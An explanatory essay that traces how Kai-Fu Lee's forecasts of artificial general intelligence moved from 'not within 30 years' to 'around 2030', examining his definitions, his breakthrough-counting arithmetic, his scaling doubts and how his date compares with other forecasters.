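# Kai-Fu Lee on when artificial general intelligence will arrive and what current AI cannot do

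## Who Kai-Fu Lee is and what he means by AGI

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese-American computer scientist, investor and author who has worked on artificial intelligence since about 1980. He runs Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm in Beijing, and 01.AI, a company he founded in 2023 that builds AI systems for businesses. He has written and spoken for years about how AI will affect work and society. In 2018 he said artificial general intelligence was decades away, but by late 2024 he endorsed a date around 2030.

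Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means AI with human-level ability across most or all mental tasks. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 to distinguish such systems from "narrow" AI, which can do only a small range of things, such as play chess. The definition is still unsettled. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous" after Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI achieved under a definition based on building a billion-dollar company. Lee's usage has also shifted, so a date he gives means little unless one knows which definition he was using.

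### From speech recognition to 01.AI

Lee took a computer science degree at Columbia University in 1983 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, where he developed the speech recogniser Sphinx, according to Time Sensitive's *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*. He described the field at that time to Tom Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon professor, in *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026). IBM's dictation software needed hours to learn each buyer's voice and made the buyer pause after every word. Bell Labs' system worked for any caller but recognised only digits. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a system that recognised fluent speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of a thousand words. The teams it funded were mostly building expert systems, programs in which people write down the rules that an expert follows. They reasoned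 that a machine could learn to read words from a spectrogram, a picture of sound, because Victor Zue, a researcher on the project, could do so.

Lee asked his supervisor, Raj Reddy, to let him try statistics instead. Reddy's answer, as Lee remembers it, was "I don't agree with you but I will support you." Lee's tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states (roughly, the sounds the speaker is making), each of which gives off a measurable signal with some probability. Given a recording A, the recogniser looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

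P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely those words are to follow one another.

The expert systems had recognised perhaps 50 or 60 per cent of words correctly. Lee's basic version reached 70 or 80 per cent. He then modelled how neighbouring sounds affect each other, so that the system treated the "a" in "bat" and the "a" in "cat" as different sounds. A visiting Japanese researcher gave him a better way to represent the signal, and he estimated the likelihood of each word from the one or two before it, a technique he took from IBM. After these changes, the system scored 96 per cent. Mitchell, writing for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), credits Lee with changing the direction of the field.

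Lee won with data and computing power, including the idle time of about 20 workstations that the rule-writers hardly used. He still holds to the IBM motto that there is "no data like more data". The 96 per cent figure, though, was for a limited task with a thousand-word vocabulary, a fixed grammar and a single subject, resource allocation.

He joined Apple as a research scientist in 1990 and later worked at Silicon Graphics. In 1998 Microsoft brought him to Beijing to set up the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, where many of China's leading AI researchers trained. According to ChinaFile's *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence in China*, he left for Google in 2005, which led to a five-month legal fight with Microsoft, and ran Google's China operations until 2009, when he started the investment fund Sinovation. The fund has since backed more than 400 companies, by VentureBeat's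 count.

Lee has money at stake in AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that it is Sinovation's biggest area of investment, and the fund was already investing in AI when he was placing AGI decades away. 01.AI adapts openly available models into agents, software that carries out tasks for a client. In early 2026 he told the Financial Times that, beyond a fee to cover costs, the company earns money only if the client's business results improve. His own account republished the interview on NetEase as *金融时报对话李开复*.

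### Deep learning, language models and "AI 2.0"

Most AI since about 2012 is based on deep learning, which uses neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Engineers give the network an example, measure how far its answer is from the right one, adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

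Lee divides the commercial history of this method into two periods. Sinovation Ventures, in its account of a talk he gave on 14 March 2023, links the first, "AI 1.0", mainly to computer vision, where machines began to outperform people at narrow perception tasks. Each new task needed its own hand-labelled data. A company with an excellent face recogniser, for example, could not help a hospital find tumours until someone had labelled thousands of scans. Lee blamed these isolated datasets and models for the years of losses at most AI 1.0 companies.

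"AI 2.0" does not need people to label its training data. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, which already contains the answer. Lee compares this to a reader who finishes nine chapters of a book, guesses the tenth, checks the guess against the real one, and does the same with more than ten million books. Engineers call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they can adapt the one general model to many different jobs at modest cost.

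In a February 2024 talk to a business audience, Lee explained why predicting words could produce something like understanding (The Economic Club of New York, 2024). He said a model is trained on far more text than its weights can store, so it cannot memorise the text and has to find the categories and patterns that make prediction possible. In the 2023 talk he used the same compression to explain why models sometimes produce confident nonsense, since they keep abstractions in place of the facts themselves. The recogniser he built for his doctorate also predicted the next word, but it used only one or two words of context, while an LLM uses thousands.

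### Several meanings of one term

In that March 2023 talk, Lee warned that AI 2.0 did not mean AGI had arrived. He was less categorical in TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee* (7 September 2023). "By some measures, we've already achieved it," he said of AGI; by others, it was "within grasp". He did not list the measures there, but several appear in his other statements.

His highest bar for AGI comes from 2020. When Project Syndicate asked him which parts of AI people had overhyped, he named visions of "omnipotent superintelligences". He said current technology could not produce them and immediately added that no known algorithms existed for AGI. He was treating the two as roughly the same thing, so AGI in this sense would far exceed human ability.

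In early 2025 Lee gave two much more modest-sounding descriptions in a single answer to the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *人民日报专访李开复*). He first explained "general" intelligence as a computer that understands human knowledge "in a similar way to a college student" and can then learn quickly in any other discipline. He said ChatGPT had been the first to make this possible, about two years before. A few sentences later he used the term AGI itself for a system "overall smarter than any human being", which he hoped to see within the coming decade. So Lee thought computers had already begun to meet the college-student standard, and he reserved the term AGI for the harder one.

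Later that year, Lee defined AGI numerically, as "AI doing 90% of tasks better than 90% of humans". He was speaking by video with the technology journalist Steven Levy at the TED AI conference in San Francisco; TEDAI's *Kai-Fu Lee* lists him among its 2025 speakers. The quotation comes from Goldfisher's *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, which expands AGI as "applied general intelligence". That expansion appears in brackets outside the quoted words, so it is most likely Goldfisher's own. In the People's Daily interview, Lee used the usual word, "artificial".

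A stricter test would take "general" literally and require a machine to do everything humans can do, both physical and mental. It is a useful outer limit because it is the only one of these tests that no system could pass without acting in the physical world.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical program runs on servers and works through text, images and software. It can pass undergraduate exams in every subject and learn an unfamiliar field in an afternoon. On a list of 1,000 tasks that people do, 700 mental and 300 physical, it beats nine in ten people at 665 of the mental tasks, does badly at the other 35, and can do none of the physical ones.

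It easily passes the college-student test but fails the test of doing everything humans can do, because it cannot fix a tap. Lee sees a similar gap in real machines. BiMBA, a business school at Peking University, reported in August 2026 that he had advised people that physical work still offered plenty of openings, because robots were "not yet nearly as capable as AI models".

The program meets the 90 per cent definition if only mental tasks count, with 665 out of 700, or 95 per cent, but falls far short if the whole list counts, with 66.5 per cent. Lee's sentence, as Goldfisher reports it, does not specify which tasks belong on the list or which humans the program is compared with. Far more than 90 per cent of people have never learned to read a chest X-ray, so a mediocre program can beat 90 per cent of humanity at it, but beating 90 per cent of radiologists is much harder. The definition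 can be fairly easy or very hard to satisfy, depending on which tasks and people are chosen.

The imagined program is "overall smarter than any human being" in the sense that no single person could match it across all 700 mental tasks. It may still lose to the best mathematician at mathematics and to the best novelist at fiction. Lee has used this breadth reading himself. At the Economic Club he said that the best system of early 2024 stood at "roughly IQ 300", that it outperformed "any single human by a mile", and that people could match it only by putting a few hundred PhDs in a room and picking the right one for each question. He extrapolated the figure from a score of about 90 on a test where he thought a member of his audience would be lucky to get 55, and he conceded that it was "not IQ exactly". He was still using the figure in December 2026, when he invited companies to imagine hiring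 10,000 AI workers "each with IQ 300", according to *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026).

That is hard to reconcile with the People's Daily interview. If a machine already outperformed any single human in February 2024, it makes little sense to hope, a year later, for AI smarter than any human within a decade. Either Lee wanted more from AGI than breadth of knowledge, or he was speaking loosely on one of the two occasions. The first reading is more charitable and fits his long-standing view that AI lacks certain human strengths.

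Suppose the imagined program exists today, a successor overtakes the best specialists in 2029, and robots catch up with plumbers in 2045. A forecaster who believed this could tell one interviewer that AGI is here, another that it is three years away, and a third that it is about two decades away, by using a different definition of AGI each time. Different definitions may explain some of the spread in Lee's statements, but not all of it, because his expectations also changed. He told the Financial Times that he had expected AI to grow over 10 or 20 years and that the speed of the past three had surprised him.

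### An old forecast about speech

Levy opened the TED AI conversation by teasing Lee. Years before, Lee had told him that speech transcription would reach human-level accuracy "within five years". Five years later, Lee made the same prediction again. "Eventually, he was right," Goldfisher writes. The published summary of the Mitchell interview includes a similar story, in which Lee repeatedly told Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, that full speech recognition would take five years. Gates was already optimistic. Schreiber (2006), in *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*, quotes him in October 1997, before Lee joined the company, expecting to have "perfected" the technology within ten years. Lee now considers the problem solved, apart from engineering matters such as noise and cost.

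Lee's first forecast to Levy was wrong, even though it concerned the field he knew best and a target much easier to check than AGI. His thesis may suggest why. A system that gets 96 per cent of words right looks nearly finished, but it took decades more to get from a thousand words on one subject to anything anyone might say. People who judge AI by its test scores also risk thinking it is closer to finished than it is.

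However, the story is weak evidence of how accurate Lee's predictions are. It is a joke retold on stage, without dates, about a single technology, and it gives no rule for correcting his other predictions. Adding a decade or two to his predictions, as the story might suggest, would have worked badly for AGI, where by his own account progress came sooner than he expected.

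## The earlier view: AGI is decades away and may never come (2018 to 2021)

Lee gave his best-known early estimate on American television in January 2019. Scott Pelley of the CBS programme 60 Minutes asked him when we would know that a machine could think like a human. Lee said that people kept raising the bar, since in his student days they had said a self-driving car would count as intelligent. Of AGI, he said, "I would say not within the next 30 years, and possibly never" (CBS News, *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*).

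His other estimates from these years were similar. In *We Are Here To Create*, a March 2018 essay for the website Edge, Lee (2018) saw nothing in current progress that would let anyone predict "strong AI", a machine that reasons across domains and has common sense. He allowed that it might come in a hundred or a thousand years, since anything was possible. That October, in an article for Fortune (2018), he called the dream of matching overall human intelligence "still very far away". In 2020, in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, he put AGI and superintelligence "many decades away". In *AI 2041*, published in 2021 with the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, he did not expect deep learning to match human intelligence "in every way" by 2041. That date is earlier than 2049, thirty years after the CBS interview, but it does not mean he had become more optimistic, because the book looked only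 20 years ahead.

Lee had a separate reason for saying "possibly never". When Pelley asked what was so insurmountable, Lee said he believed in "the sanctity of our soul", and that neural networks could not explain much of human love and compassion. He added that people had solved previously unsolved problems, but that it would be irresponsible of him to predict a date. His answer is closer to a statement of faith than to a forecast, and it is relevant to AGI only if AGI must be able to love. He based "30 years" on an engineering argument, which he repeated in much the same form from 2018 to 2021.

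### The engineering argument

Lee's argument starts from what deep learning does. In the Edge essay, he called the AI of the day an optimiser that learns to do one thing extremely well from a lot of data in one domain. His example was a loan-approval program that takes in everything the bank knows about an applicant and gives a probability of default, say 23 per cent. He expected it to beat 99 per cent of human loan officers, but that probability is all it can produce, and he did not think that counted as intelligence. According to a passage from the 2021 book in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, deep learning works well only with massive amounts of relevant data, a narrow domain and a concrete goal to optimise.

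In 2019 Lee told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Kai-Fu Lee: AI Superpowers*, that a person must find a problem and choose what to optimise before AI can work on it. He therefore thought it would be very hard for AI to discover a new drug or manage a company, where profit competes with staff satisfaction and brand reputation.

Lee thought general intelligence needed a different sort of ability. In 2020 he listed six such abilities for Project Syndicate: learning in many domains, learning that does not depend on any domain, understanding natural language, common-sense reasoning, planning, and learning from a few examples. He treated self-awareness, humour, love and empathy as a further step. Nobody knew how to build any of these. In his own summary of *AI 2041*, Lee said this was because we do not know how the brain learns and applies such abilities, so we cannot teach them to a machine.

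Lee's own career provides a counterexample to that reason. His speech recogniser beat the systems that copied a human expert, without any theory of how the brain hears. In the Edge essay he insisted that deep learning "has nothing to do with the way our brain works", while granting that it recognised faces better than people did. If engineers could surpass people at recognising faces without understanding the brain, their ignorance of how people reason does not show that machine reasoning is far off.

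Lee also held that each missing ability would take a scientific advance at least as large as deep learning, and that such advances are rare. At an event in October 2018 he said there had been only one breakthrough in the history of AI, according to Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*. The article dates it to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition contest called ImageNet. They trained a neural network on labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li had assembled, and became the first entrants to pass 75 per cent accuracy. Lee described later feats, such as beating people at Go or diagnosing cancer, as "mere applications" of that discovery. MIT Technology Review likewise traced nearly every AI achievement of the decade back to Hinton's work.

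Lee was most persuasive when he explained why other people expected more. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had improved so quickly that some observers extrapolated from it to superintelligence. Lee replied that they were mistaking exponential growth in the uses of deep learning for exponential growth in inventions like it, and that the growth in uses would stop once companies had built them all. He had seen a similar pattern in statistical speech recognition, which improved for about a decade and then levelled off. The claim also suited his business, since a fund that backs applications does well if the science is already done.

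Several prominent researchers agreed that AI still needed more breakthroughs. According to Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018), Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, expected to need "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs". VentureBeat's *AI is still several breakthroughs away from reality* reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said at least half a dozen major breakthroughs were needed. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that deep learning was essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns and would need other techniques alongside it.

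### "A dozen more" and GPT-3

In a passage of *AI 2041* that Goodreads reproduces in full, Lee named six things that researchers had barely begun to understand how to model: creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness. He wrote that these were "likely to require a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning", but did not explain why six problems would need twelve breakthroughs. He thought the field was unlikely to make a dozen in twenty years because it had made only one "in over sixty years".

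The same chapter covers GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Lee judged it weak in causal reasoning, abstract thinking, common sense and intentional creativity, according to a reader's book notes published by Principus. He was much more optimistic about its successors. Strategic Finance's *AI 20 Years from Now* quotes him imagining that in 20 years GPT-3 might have read every work ever written, watched every video and built "its own model of the world", and that people would only have to ask it the right question. He also predicted that tens of thousands of developers would build apps on such a model, and he quoted this prediction in the 2023 foreword to Lee and Chen's *AI 2041*.

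Lee expected something much like today's chatbots within two decades, but he did not think they would lead to AGI. He also considered AGI the wrong test. He called the obsession with it "narcissistic" because it treats human intelligence as the gold standard for AI, which works differently.

### The arithmetic

Lee concluded only that a dozen breakthroughs in 20 years was unlikely. Taken literally, his figures make it all but impossible. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of one every 60 years. The expected number in 20 years is then m = 20/60, or one third, and the chance of exactly k breakthroughs follows the Poisson formula:

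P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The chances for twelve or more add up to about 3 in 10^15. For even odds of twelve or more, m would have to be about 11.7, or 35 times its current value, which means a discovery as important as deep learning roughly every 21 months.

A single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The usual 95 per cent interval for one event in 60 years runs from about one every 2,400 years to one every 11. But even at one every 11 years, the chance of twelve in 20 years is below one in a million. Lee's conclusion therefore holds even if the estimated rate is far too low, but it depends on two guesses, that the rate is constant and that twelve events are needed.

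Hassabis's estimate of the number of breakthroughs needed varied by a factor of two within one sentence. The number of past breakthroughs is also uncertain. In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) gave neural networks (1957) and backpropagation (1986) as examples. Backpropagation computes how to adjust a network's weights during training. Adding the deep learning of 2012 and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, makes four in about 60 years. In a later interview published by CEO Interviews, Lee named "three big things", all between 2012 and 2022: deep learning, transformers and ChatGPT.

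| Assumed pace | Expected in 20 years | Chance of 12 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 60 years (Lee in 2021) | 0.33 | 3 in 10^15 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Four in 60 years | 1.33 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 400 |
| Three in 10 years (Lee's later list) | 6 | 2% | 55% |

The bottom row overstates the pace, because its ten years begin and end with a breakthrough and one of its three breakthroughs is a product built on another. Still, two debatable changes to the assumptions raise the probability from practically zero to more than half. Lee himself gave a reason to doubt that the rate would stay constant. In the book's introduction he wrote that researchers had about a trillion times more computing power for AI experiments than when he started out, and that "the days of slow progress are over". He was thinking mostly of applications, but more computing power ought to speed up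 discovery as well. He also wrote there that he avoided speculating about fundamental breakthroughs, though he does so in the passage on AGI.

### Whether scale might be enough

Some people at the time thought AGI needed few or no new ideas. srconstantin had heard "generally well-informed people" say that bigger and better versions of existing deep learning systems would soon reach human-level cognition, and wrote an essay to disagree. According to Lee's summary on Quotewise, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist at Google, predicted AGI by 2029. Fridman took a milder view, telling Lee his intuition was that data could take AI "extremely far".

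Lee answered with the example of self-driving cars. He said huge amounts of data would probably be enough for self-driving trucks on motorways, but a car that could drive anywhere would likely need technologies nobody yet had. He thought the same about language, and found it "hard to imagine" that pure machine learning could produce full conversation on any subject.

Yet the history in Lee's Edge essay supports the opposing view. He wrote that the neural networks and statistical methods of the 1980s stalled, and many people concluded that the approach was a dead end. He thought the failure "had nothing to do with technology", since researchers had already invented most of what they needed but lacked data and computing power. The same shortage might explain later apparent dead ends.

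By 2021 Lee thought AGI might arrive or might never come. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, an interview with Gardels, he said that systems like GPT-3 got "better and better" with more data and computing power. But he also said that "we may never reach a true artificial general intelligence" unless researchers found a way to make AI smarter without simply adding more of both.

### The premise that gave way

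The first claim to fail was that deep learning does one task at a time. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could converse on almost any subject, and it came from machine learning alone. Lee conceded the point the following summer in his foreword to the paperback, where he described single-domain models as belonging to the age of AI 1.0.

His lists of missing abilities may have begun to shift even earlier. The list in *AI 2041* leaves out language understanding and learning across domains, which were on his 2020 list, and GPT-3 came out between the two. The difference could be chance, since he offered both lists as examples. In an excerpt from the book in TIME (2021), he still said AI's power lay in single-domain tasks.

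A defender of the early view can reply that progress did need breakthroughs and got them, but this doesn't fit how Lee counted breakthroughs at the time. The defense would count the transformer and, arguably, the training behind reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Lee did call the transformer a "breakthrough" in the 2023 foreword. But when *AI 2041* came out, the transformer was four years old and the book described it, and he still counted only one breakthrough in the history of AI. By the standard he applied to AlphaGo in 2018, the transformer was one more application of deep learning.

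The reply preserves one premise at the expense of another. If the transformer and reasoning training count as breakthroughs, they came within about a dozen years of the one in 2012, and a rate of one in 60 years is far too low. If they do not count, a single breakthrough was enough to close several of the gaps that Lee thought would each need their own. The second reading weakens the argument more, because it leaves no way to tell how many breakthroughs the remaining gaps require, if any. Neither reading settles the dates, as 2041 and 2049 are still well ahead.

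Lee still believes in breakthroughs. According to CEO Interviews' summary of his 2026 conversation with Tom Mitchell, he said he was surprised by how far scaling and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had taken the transformer. He then advised doctoral students either to find a company that would lend them computing power or to invent the transformer's successor.

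## The later view: AGI within about a decade (2023 to 2026)

Lee changed his mind about AGI gradually, and he did not give a new date for it until the end of 2024. In March 2023 he said that AI 2.0 was not yet AGI. According to Sinovation Ventures, he listed creativity, strategic thinking, common sense across domains, self-awareness, empathy and love as things it could not fully reproduce. By September he was telling TIME that AGI had already arrived "by some measures". OpenAI had released GPT-4 on the day of the March talk, so he had seen a much better model by then. TIME's definition of AGI was also different. It meant a technology that does most cognitive tasks better than a human, which a machine could be without self-awareness or love.

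Lee retracted his earlier view most frankly in February 2024, at The Economic Club of New York. Caroline Hyde of Bloomberg asked how the pace of progress could have surprised someone with his background. Lee replied that his 2021 book had described generative AI correctly, but he hadn't expected it so soon. He also admitted that he had found it "inconceivable" that AGI could emerge from a machine teaching itself to predict the next word, and had thought "five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed" (in the book, he had put the number at a dozen). "But Open AI was proven right," he said, adding that it had surprised 99 per cent of the AI community. So he had misjudged the method as well as the speed, and his earlier dates depended on his view of the method.

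### "Around 2030"

Lee gave a date for AGI in December 2024, at the T-EDGE conference in China. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) summarised his forecast as seven years, which would mean the end of 2031. In the transcript below that summary, however, Lee attributes an estimate of "around 2030" to the research group Epoch AI and calls it "quite reliable". He does not mention seven years, although the organisers edited the transcript and may have cut the remark. "Around 2030" is the better supported figure, though Lee endorsed that estimate rather than working it out himself. He did not define AGI in that answer, but he said AI would come to do more than humans can, though perhaps not everything that humans can do.

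As Lee retold Epoch's reasoning, AGI needs an improvement on GPT-4 as large as GPT-4's improvement on GPT-2. He seems to have had in mind *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch published in August 2024. They estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. GPT-2, from 2019, took roughly 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, or 10,000 times as many. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 10,000 times as many again. The computing power used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase takes

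log(10,000) / log(4) ≈ 6.6 years

Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that ends in late 2029.

This is a forecast about training runs. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a leap in ability as drastic as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 might follow, but they did not predict AGI by 2030. That prediction requires the further assumption that one more leap of this size is enough, which Lee presented as if it were Epoch's finding. The assumption could be true, but that depends on how far GPT-4 was from AGI, which one cannot determine by counting operations.

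A few weeks later, in the People's Daily interview, he said he hoped for AGI "within the coming decade". This looser estimate allows any year up to about 2035, so it is compatible with 2030, though he set a high bar by describing AGI as a system smarter overall than any human.

Lee does not appear to have given another date for AGI since then. His 2026 interviews with the Financial Times, the consultancy Capgemini and Fortune contain no estimate. After telling the Financial Times that the past three years had surprised him, he added, "We still have a long way to go." In December 2026 he said that language models and agents had developed "faster than my prediction". According to Ganglani, he was referring to his 2019 prediction that AI could displace about 40 per cent of jobs within 15 years, rather than his AGI estimate.

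### Lee's doubts about scaling

Lee's date rests on an extrapolation of scaling, yet at the same conference he argued that scaling was becoming less efficient. Returns diminish even when a scaling law holds perfectly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with computing power C roughly as

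L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by another 11 per cent. Lee worried that developers would also run short of what they need to continue.

He gave two reasons. The first was that the world has only so much text, which he considered the most concentrated form of intelligence. Developers can train on video or machine-generated data, but he thought the results were imperfect. The second was that chips training one model together must keep exchanging results, and the more chips there are, the more time they spend on the exchange. By his figures, two chips do the work of 1.95, but the performance of 200,000 chips might be closer to that of 100,000.

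Those two figures are consistent only if the losses get much worse at large scale. If every doubling gave 1.95 times the work, 100,000 chips would do the work of about 66,000, and the next doubling would still nearly double the output. Sevilla and colleagues examined both of Lee's limits and expected electricity and chip manufacturing to hold developers back first, with communication delays a more distant problem. They were therefore less concerned about these limits than Lee, who had cited their group for his date.

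Lee had said that pretraining would still yield progress, but at rising cost and with shrinking benefits. Results from 2026 also count against his expectation of shrinking benefits. In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. From these data, the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown.

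His two physical claims may still be true, since better training methods could speed up progress even while text stays scarce and large clusters waste time on communication. The record also covers only one company and one kind of data. But it does weaken the practical conclusion many people drew from such claims, that pretraining was nearly exhausted.

Lee saw reasoning models as a second way to advance AI. He compared ordinary language models to human "fast thinking" and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to "slow thinking", in which a person reflects on an answer and revises it. Developers could now scale both training and the computing power spent on each answer, and he called this combination a pathway toward AGI.

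He also noted that larger models and models that think for longer take more time to answer. If answers took 60 minutes instead of 5 seconds, he said, the model would be unsuitable for most uses. His remedy was to make the underlying model very fast, largely by storing results instead of recomputing them. If slow thinking makes a model 20 times slower, a 3-second answer takes a minute, but a 0.3-second answer takes only 6 seconds.

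### Why 01.AI stayed out of the race

Lee's company, 01.AI, made speed and low cost its research policy. He told the T-EDGE audience that it required its researchers to avoid "overly ambitious AGI experiments" and pursue "practical and effective innovation". He compared the choice to the one between IBM's huge business machines and the personal computers of Apple and Microsoft.

Money was a large part of the reason. In the People's Daily interview he described OpenAI's approach as spending ten times more every year and a half until the model beats humans, and he called this "not feasible for China". At that rate, a training budget of $100 million would grow to $1 trillion in six years.

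At the end of 2024, 01.AI was still promoting its own model, Yi-Lightning, and promising to make the fastest and cheapest models in the world's top class. By early 2026 it had turned to adapting open-source models. So Lee expects AGI fairly soon but runs a company that is not trying to build it. That makes commercial sense if latecomers can still use or copy what the leaders achieve, but much less if the first company to reach AGI takes everything.

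### One winner or several

Lee attributes the winner-take-all view to American laboratories, above all OpenAI. He told the Financial Times that they expect AGI to arrive as "a giant step function when one company cracks it", and that they expect this company to then squash all the others. On that view, it makes sense to keep methods secret, and $50 billion is a cheap investment in a company that will one day be worth $50 trillion. Lee found this view "somewhat credible". He said people in China generally expect "a linear trajectory where the winner will change".

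In Capgemini Research Institute's *Open vs. Closed AI Models* (2026), Lee called the idea of one AGI squashing everyone "unlikely, though not impossible". He described an alternative in which four American and two Chinese companies reach AGI within months of one another, each serving its own market. If American companies come to dominate, he expects them to do so through the business that grows up around a product, as Microsoft did with Windows.

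His evidence is how closely the followers have kept up. He told Capgemini that Chinese models had trailed American ones by six to nine months, and that open models had trailed closed ones by about the same. In the Financial Times he said the gap had shrunk to about three months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, then widened to perhaps twelve. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he put it at six to twelve months. Lee compares the followers to the second country to reach the moon, which has an easier job because it knows the trip is possible.

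But a steady lag in months does not rule out a single winner. Suppose a follower is nine months behind, and AGI makes the leader's research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches AGI, the leader will have made progress that would have taken seven and a half years at the old pace. Several companies would have reached AGI within months of one another, as Lee describes, but one would still be far ahead. The disagreement therefore depends on how much AGI would speed up AI research, and past gaps between models are weak evidence of that.

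Followers also learn by studying what the leaders release, but the leaders now withhold some of their best work. Lee mentioned that Anthropic had offered its powerful Mythos model only to top American technology firms. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations came from an internal model more capable than its newly released GPT-6 Astra. Knowing that something is possible still helps followers, but they learn less when they cannot experiment with the model that did it.

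Both accounts serve the business interests of those who give them. As Lee points out, OpenAI needs investors to believe in a single winner. Lee's own company, 01.AI, sells services built on open models, so it needs there to be several winners.

### How his date compares

Lee's forecast of "around 2030" was striking for him in December 2024, but by autumn 2026 several prominent forecasters expected AGI sooner. Hassabis, who in 2018 had thought AI needed at least half a dozen more breakthroughs, had shortened his estimate from 3–5 years to 2–3, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) in the Chinese news outlet The Paper. That would put a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind in late 2028 or 2029. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the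 cognitive things people typically can, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set a much higher bar and still gave an early date. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

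Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil also co-wrote the Epoch report that Lee's date seems to rest on, so a person can accept its forecast about training runs and still expect full automation a decade after 2030.

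Different definitions explain some of this spread, but Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about roughly the same kind of system. Much of their disagreement, like that between Lee and the American laboratories, is about whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development. Lee's date falls between Erdil's and the AI Futures Project's. He has said little about such acceleration, and his argument from GPT-2 and GPT-4 does not depend on it.

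Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Its review also shows how much a score can depend on how the model is tested. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

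In 2025 Lee defined AGI as AI that does 90 per cent of tasks better than 90 per cent of humans, which one can at least try to measure. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as the paid professional's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

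That figure is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent that Lee requires, because the index compares AI with one paid professional on each project. An agent that matches the professional almost certainly beats 90 per cent of humanity at that work. If Lee meant people in general, AI can therefore do at least roughly 41.3 per cent of this work by his standard. The true share could be much higher, because nobody compared the failed projects with an ordinary person's attempt. If he meant 90 per cent of professionals, matching one of them is not enough, and the true share is probably lower. The index also leaves out physical work, care and most of what people do together in person.

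The index is more useful as a measure of speed. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, from 0.026 to 0.70. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9, a further 13-fold increase. At the same rate, reaching it would take about ten months, until around September 2027. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the projects that agents still fail may well be the hardest.

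## What Lee says AI still cannot do, and how the claims stand up

Lee now calls analytical work "left brain" and says AI is already better at it than people. He calls empathy, taste, vision and intuition "right brain" and says AI lacks them. The labels separate the abilities he has conceded to AI since 2018 from the ones he still reserves for people, and have little to do with anatomy.

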